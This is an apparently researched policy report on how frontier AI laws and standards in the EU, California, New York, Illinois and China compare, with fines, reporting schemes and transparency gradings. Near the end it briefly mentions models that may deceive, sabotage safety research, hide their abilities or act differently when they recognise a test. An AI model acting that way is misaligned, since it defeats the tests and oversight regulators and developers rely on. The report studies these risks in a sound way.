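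The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It extends to contractors, job applicants and former staff, and in some cases protects people who go public. The AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool. But the directive may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco, because a US court wouldn't normally apply it. China's Interim Measures let users complain to the authorities, but don't protect employees who do so.

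A dispute at OpenAI shows how narrow the American protection can be. On 9 October, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

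Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not protect them, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Legislators could close this gap by adding a developer's appointed evaluators and auditors to the list of people employees may safely tell. The law would still need to limit what employees can share, since a company has good reasons to control who sees its weights or security weaknesses. Without this protection, an auditor in Illinois could interview staff who fear losing their jobs over a frank answer.

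### The maximum penalties

| Jurisdiction | Who acts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
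| China | Regulators, under the Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most damaging security failures |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 3% of that revenue, or $600 million, in the EU. In California, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the developer's annual revenue.

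California can penalise several violations at once, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If the developer failed to publish a transparency report and missed four quarterly summaries, a court might find five violations and impose up to $5 million. In New York, the same five could cost up to $13 million if the court treated the last four as later violations. The largest EU fine for the developer would equal California's maximum penalty for 600 violations.

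The Commission would probably set a first fine well below the maximum. Losing access to the EU market could be the greater threat to a company of this size. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months without those sales would cost it about $670 million.

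## Can one compliance programme serve every jurisdiction?

A developer that sells in Europe and the United States can do most of its safety work once, using the same tests, risk assessments and security measures everywhere, but it has to write different documents for different authorities. Several international standards and reporting schemes are meant to bring national rules closer together, but none of them exempts a developer from the laws on frontier models.

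### Standards and what they certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known international standard for AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and internal reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside body can inspect the organisation and certify it. A certified company has a working process for managing risk, but its models may still be dangerous, because the inspectors don't test them. Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifying bodies.

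NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A profile for generative AI, added in July 2024, applies these functions to 12 risks, including help with weapons and invented facts, and suggests just over 200 actions. NIST doesn't certify companies against either document.

These documents give little legal protection. In Texas, a company has a defence if it substantially follows the generative AI profile, or another recognised framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review. But the Texas law mainly bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, so the defence wouldn't help a developer sued under California's SB 53. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards,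 and industry-consensus best practices". A developer can therefore cite its ISO certificate in its safety framework, but the state can still fine it for breaking that framework.

In the EU, a company that follows EN 18286, the quality-management standard written for the AI Act, gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the quality-management duties on high-risk systems. A model developer that also sells a recruitment tool can use the standard for the tool but not for the model inside it. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

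A European standard on risk management is further behind. The draft went to national standards bodies for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it among 35 standards under development. Article 40 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to order standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission has put that off, and Bertuzzi (2025) warned that technical advances could make such standards less relevant by the time they arrive.

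In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected and the task the AI was performing. If governments used these criteria, a developer could fill in similar forms everywhere. But each government would still decide which events must be reported and how soon, and the EU and the US states differ most on these points.

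| Instrument | Subject | What a company can get | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Certificate from an outside body | Possibly a defence in Texas |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Managing AI risks | No official certificate | A defence in Texas, for the profile |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity | EU, for high-risk systems only |
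| European risk management standard | Risks of high-risk systems | Nothing yet | None yet |
| G7 reporting framework | A company's own account of its practices | A published report | None |
| OECD incident framework | Contents of an incident report | A common format | None |

### Why none of them settles how to test a frontier model

Most of these documents describe how a company should organise its work. The NIST profile, for example, recommends adversarial testing but sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A test standard would have to specify the tasks, how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, and the result that should trigger extra safeguards. Experts disagree about all three, and the tasks go out of date quickly. Hacking challenges that were difficult for one model may be trivial for its successor. Publishing the tasks is also a problem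 because developers may train on them, even by accident.

China has set pass marks for how often a chatbot's answers must be acceptable, but this is much easier to measure than the most help a model could give a skilled attacker.

Standards bodies could start by agreeing on how to report a test. If every developer stated the tools, number of attempts and computing time it had used, the AI Office could compare two hacking scores even if the companies had set different limits on these. Agreeing on reporting would require much less consensus than setting common limits.

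### Who files reports under the G7 scheme?

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 companies have been able to describe how they follow the code in voluntary public reports, which the OECD collects, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The reporting questions now cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and ways to show where content came from, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

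The OECD published 25 reports under the Hiroshima AI reporting framework in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to the end of November. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea all filed reports. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers are not on the list. Eligibility depends on an organisation's home country, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This may explain why no Chinese developers are listed, but not why Meta and xAI are missing. Mistral AI was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May to report under a new version of the framework (OECD, 2026), but it was not on the list six months later.

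In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first reports for the OECD. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But the organisations answered in free text, and UDLAP, a Mexican university, noted in a summary that the reports contained few figures and were hard to compare.

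The new version addresses part of that complaint. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it adds tick-boxes so readers can count how many companies report a given practice. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that business customers could use the reports to compare AI products. That seems optimistic, because the OECD publishes the reports without checking them. Companies could tick the box for adversarial testing whether specialists spent a month on it or someone spent an afternoon trying a list of prompts.

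Filing a G7 report takes little extra work for a company that already complies with EU law. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's site, reports a comparison of the G7 scheme with the AI Act and the Code by the French research centre CeSIA. About 80% of the scheme's questions touch on EU requirements, and 58% of those (about 46% of all the questions) align with them strongly or partly. A signatory of the Code can reuse its evidence in a G7 report, but the OECD states that taking part in the G7 scheme doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework.

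### One developer under four sets of rules

CSIS found that the nine frontier AI regimes govern models in similar ways. Besides the four elements common to all of them, nearly all require protection against theft and most protect whistleblowers. The regimes differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. A developer can therefore build its programme around the EU Code and add what only the states require.

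All four sets of rules cover the company from the hacking example. Suppose it releases a new model in mid-2028, when all of Illinois's duties apply.

A company can write one safety framework to cover several jurisdictions. The August 2025 version of METR's template drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. In November, METR added California's requirements, including a section on reporting the risks of internal use, and marked which passages came from which source. For New York, the company should describe each topic in detail. The Code's provisions on internal governance already go further than the states' rules, including by calling for enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible for risk, according to the European Commission's study of those roles.

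With a single framework, a commitment written for the EU might become enforceable in California. Limits on harmful manipulation, for instance, go beyond what SB 53 requires. If a company includes them in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the Attorney General could argue that exceeding them is a violation. The company could reduce this risk by stating which passages make up its California framework. Anthropic went further in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older voluntary policy.

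The company can also run one set of tests. Results on weapons, hacking and loss of control are relevant under all four sets of rules, while only the EU requires work on manipulation. The company reports the results in full to the AI Office and in summary to the public. The two accounts must be consistent, or the company risks breaking the states' bans on misleading statements.

Incident reporting rules are harder to combine, because no single regime is the strictest. Even a company that followed the EU's longer list would miss some events that the states require companies to report, such as certain cases of deception that causes no harm. A company needs one log of everything unusual, a separate decision for each regime about whether to report, and an internal alert set to the earliest deadline.

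Published comparisons of reporting periods can mislead a compliance team. Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025) describes the EU's period as similar to California's, and Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, also compares how the two treat incidents. Both comparisons use the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which apply to a different kind of provider. A developer that planned on about 15 days in both places would miss the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

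The Illinois audit is extra work because the Code's outside evaluators don't check whether a company followed its framework. CSIS notes that the Illinois auditor also has legal duties and can face penalties, so an informal letter from a friendly evaluator would not be enough. An ISO certificate may make the audit quicker because the company will already have organised its records, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its published promises.

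| Work | Can the company reuse it? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everywhere | Full text to the AI Office; published with redactions in the states |
| Model tests | Everywhere | Manipulation tests for the EU only |
| Protection of model weights | Everywhere | The Code sets a minimum level of attacker |
| Transparency report | In the three states | Machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois |
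| Summaries of internal-use risks | In the three states | Separate recipients |
| Model Report | No | Confidential, for the AI Office |
| Incident reports | The facts only | Triggers, deadlines and forms |
| Yearly audit | No | Illinois only |

Testing and security probably cost the most, and the company does them once. Apart from the audit, the work it has to repeat for other jurisdictions is mostly writing.

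### Will EU rules spread?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It can happen when companies apply the rules to all their customers or when other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought both were likely for parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal. They expected the effect on companies to be strongest among large US firms selling high-risk systems.

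Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA, a think tank, identified Peru as the main imitator and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concluded that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentation, in which governments pursue similar aims in their own ways and learn from one another.

CSIS similarly explains the resemblance between the Code and the state laws by noting that many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another working group and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53.

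The effect on companies is more disputed, and Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing arguments. Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, a research group, argues that signatories will give every market the version that meets the Code, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive. Christoph replies that only the documents need to differ between markets. In Christoph's account, EU privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which all markets share anyway, and supplying full documentation in Europe and the minimum elsewhere costs little.

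The two disagree less than this suggests, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing the risks of these models may eventually require changing the models themselves, and the EU could influence those changes if it specified its requirements early enough. But the EU may be too slow. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear.

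The answer also depends on the safety measure. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, every customer gets the altered model. Strong protection for the weights also benefits everyone, as long as it covers every copy. Identity checks, request filters and monitoring, however, are part of the service around the model, so a developer could switch them on for users in France and off for users in Kenya. Iradukunda's argument works well for training and security but much less well for these controls.

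Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta withheld image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, and Apple delayed most of its AI features there until 2025. Meta's problem was privacy law and Apple blamed competition law, so neither case tests the Code, but both show that a company may launch later in Europe, or not at all, rather than change its product worldwide. A signatory could likewise release a frontier model in the US first and finish the Code's full assessment before releasing it in Europe.

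Changes to companies' safety frameworks give mixed evidence that the Code influences what they do outside Europe. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, which applies beyond Europe. This looks like the Code's influence, although Google attributed the change to its own research. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its main framework in April 2025, before signing the Code, which made manipulation a compulsory risk. An Oxford study cited by CSIS found that companies' frameworks already matched much of the Code in 2025. Where the Code describes what companies were doing anyway, we can't tell from their behaviour whether the Code influenced them.

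The Code will probably have its widest effect through testing, training and security, because a developer does these once for a model it sells everywhere. California may have more influence abroad on disclosure, because a regulator in Brazil, for example, can read a framework published for California on the day it appears but has no right to see the Model Report that the Code requires for the same model.

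## Do developers comply, and does it make AI safer?

Most public evidence on compliance comes from researchers and campaigners who grade the documents developers publish. Regulators hold better evidence, including Model Reports and incident reports, but keep it confidential. The graders usually expect more than the law requires, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking any law.

### Grades for safety frameworks

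*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed grading. It scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That is a fairer target than 100%, because at least one developer has already made each of those commitments. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, where the former would score 75% and the latter scored 20%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would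 accept.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. A company with strict but unwritten procedures would score poorly. The scores also date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the law's effect.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators, including safety tests, whistleblowing policies and responses to incidents. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F.

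| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold.

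The index reflects the institute's own priorities. Grades depend partly on companies' military work and on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which the frontier laws mention. Mistral got an F and has no published framework, but it signed the EU Code, which doesn't require full publication, so the AI Office may have a document that the reviewers couldn't see.

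### Changes that readers would miss

Outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if they notice when it changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through them. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own announcement or changelog would learn about it.

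Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies left out 118 (30%) entirely, and for another 134 (34%) they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They properly described only the remaining 140 (36%).

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. But companies also added 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision.

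One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, concerned models that substantially accelerate research. The old version illustrated this with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it announced the update. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access, but it made this optional and did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

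Zhu's percentages depend on some difficult judgements. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks, which is awkward in a study that covers Anthropic. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it. The share of changes that companies didn't clearly announce also falls from 64% to 49% if one counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

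Most of these omissions were probably legal, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a public list of every changed commitment.

xAI may be an exception. Zhu counted 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 versions and found no published account of them. SB 53 was in force by June, so if xAI counted as a large frontier developer and the revision as a whole was material, the company had to publish its reasons. Zhu measures only what readers can see, though, and doesn't accuse xAI of a breach.

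Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. It also withdrew three earlier versions of the separate framework it wrote for SB 53, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

### Model cards and training data

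Developers disclose less about their models than about their safety plans. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores thirteen companies from 0 to 100 on what they reveal about how they build and test their main models and how people use them. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

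The drop from 58 to 41 partly reflects new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies often published the results of risk evaluations but not enough detail for anyone to repeat the evaluations. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers. California's transparency reports won't necessarily fix this, because SB 53 requires only summaries.

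Some developers have published model cards late or not at all. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU duties applied yet. Today, a large developer that published three weeks late would break SB 53 if the law covered the model, but a company could still argue, as OpenAI did, that a particular release didn't need a report.

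*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer might rationally ignore a training-data disclosure law if complying would expose it to copyright or privacy claims. It finds no clear way to enforce AB 2013, California's training-data law, and puts the penalty under the state's unfair competition law at up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. Withholding this information is riskier in the EU, where fines are much larger.

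### What the graders want and what the law requires

| What graders look for | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable limit on acceptable risk | The company describes its own thresholds | Measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks |
| A senior risk officer | The company describes its governance | Someone must hold each responsibility; a risk officer is one option |
| A public list of every changed commitment | New version and reasons only | Changelog for the AI Office |
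| Test methods that outsiders can repeat | Public summary | Full details for the AI Office |
| A pledge to pause | Only if the company's framework contains one | The company can't proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable |

A low grade is therefore better evidence of a problem under the Code than under SB 53, although under the Code outsiders often can't see the document that would confirm the problem or rule it out.

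### Alleged breaches

The best-documented public accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this category required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

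OpenAI denied any breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But the company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

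The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release and publishing its reasons, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Still, OpenAI now faces a possible fine for departing from its framework, when a year earlier it would have faced only criticism.

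California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws, but the state is also trying to hold OpenAI to its public statements. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests while deliberately leaving safeguards off the models it was testing. According to Boone, the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices. Smalley reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and made extensive efforts to be transparent.

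In August, the commissioner said some developers hadn't published the required summary of their training data, which is the closest the EU has come to an official allegation. She didn't name them, so the public can't hear their side. The Commission's inquiries into the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks may produce something more definite, but opening an inquiry doesn't establish that a company broke the rules.

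### Does disclosure change conduct?

In theory, disclosure makes AI safer in four steps. A company publishes its plans and test results, outsiders compare them with those of its competitors, regulators and customers hold the company to its word, and the company improves to avoid penalties or embarrassment.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, although they might have done so anyway as their models became more capable. The gradings show that comparison is possible too, but it takes more work than most customers would do before choosing a chatbot. Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, and the whole project took a year.

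The evidence on the third step is the Midas Project's complaint and California's lawsuit. They show that critics and prosecutors can use a company's published promises against it, but not yet that a company faces consequences for breaking them.

The best evidence of improvement is that grading companies on disclosure leads them to disclose more. For the 2024 transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes for doing so. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But publishing more about a model doesn't make it safer, and none of the four gradings shows that a developer tested a model more thoroughly, delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because it had to publish.

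The weakened pledges to pause are evidence against the theory. Four leading companies retreated from these public promises even though critics watch the subject closely. Some made any pause conditional on what competitors do, which suggests that they feared falling behind more than they feared criticism.

Zhu's figures don't settle whether legal enforcement leads companies to weaken their promises. Among revisions with a published account, 78% of changes to existing commitments loosened them before SB 53 took effect, and 72% did afterwards. The share of changes that companies did not clearly announce rose from 60% to 67%. Either difference could be due to chance, because there were only three revisions before the law and five after it.

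Major incidents may influence companies more than paperwork does. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, a month after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the request to the company's security failures.

Even with perfect disclosure, the tests that companies report can't support every safety claim. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, so a model used a million times a day could fail 1,000 times daily. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test, as some models can, more runs of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't detect one. A company that claims its model has no hidden aims would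 need other evidence, for instance from studying the model's internal workings, and the methods for that are still immature.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., early 2026) concluded that it was too early to tell how well the new rules work. Ten months later, it still seems too early to judge their effects on safety, but there is now much more to say about the documents.

Defenders of SB 53 reasonably reply that legislators designed the law partly to find out what works. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. Disclosure laws let companies try different safety practices and let legislators see the results before writing stricter rules. On this view, critics who say SB 53 hasn't yet made models safer are judging it too soon.

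This defence holds only if the law produces the evidence, and so far its record is mixed. The frameworks have given researchers plenty to study, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the most important incident of the year. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Legislators could also require each transparency report to state what the company changed because of its risk assessment, such as a delayed release or a new safeguard. The EU's Model Report already includes a question on whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release. Researchers would learn more about the effect on safety from a few years of such answers than from another round of grades.

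### Costs, small companies and open models

There is little solid data on what compliance costs. Most duties under the state frontier laws fall on large companies, which can afford the staff. Compliance is harder for small companies, open-source developers and companies that regard their methods as secret.

xAI made the argument about secrecy in court. It sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company says its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. A general description gives away much less than the data would, but a list of sources could still tell a competitor where to look, so the cost depends on how much detail the state demands.

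Small developers can produce good documentation. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google or Meta, ranked in the top three of the transparency index alongside IBM, and AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. However, the index didn't measure how much staff time the documentation took, and companies that wrote their own reports and worked closely with the researchers scored considerably higher.

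Companies that release their models' weights don't always document those models openly. Among such companies, Wan and colleagues' transparency scores averaged 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs but 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

Many people who share models online seem unsure what the EU expects of them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 English-language pages on Hugging Face that mentioned the AI Act, up to 3 September 2026. On 1,128 of them (81%), the publisher mostly gave a short statement about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone had complied.

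The study calls this documentation insufficient, but its figures don't show how many publishers comply with the Act. A publisher can meet the Act's requirements without mentioning the Act, for example by posting a training-data summary on the official template. Many other publishers have no duties as model providers because they made only small changes to someone else's model. The study recommends tools that help publishers write these documents and check them at scale. Such tools would most help individual publishers who have no lawyer.
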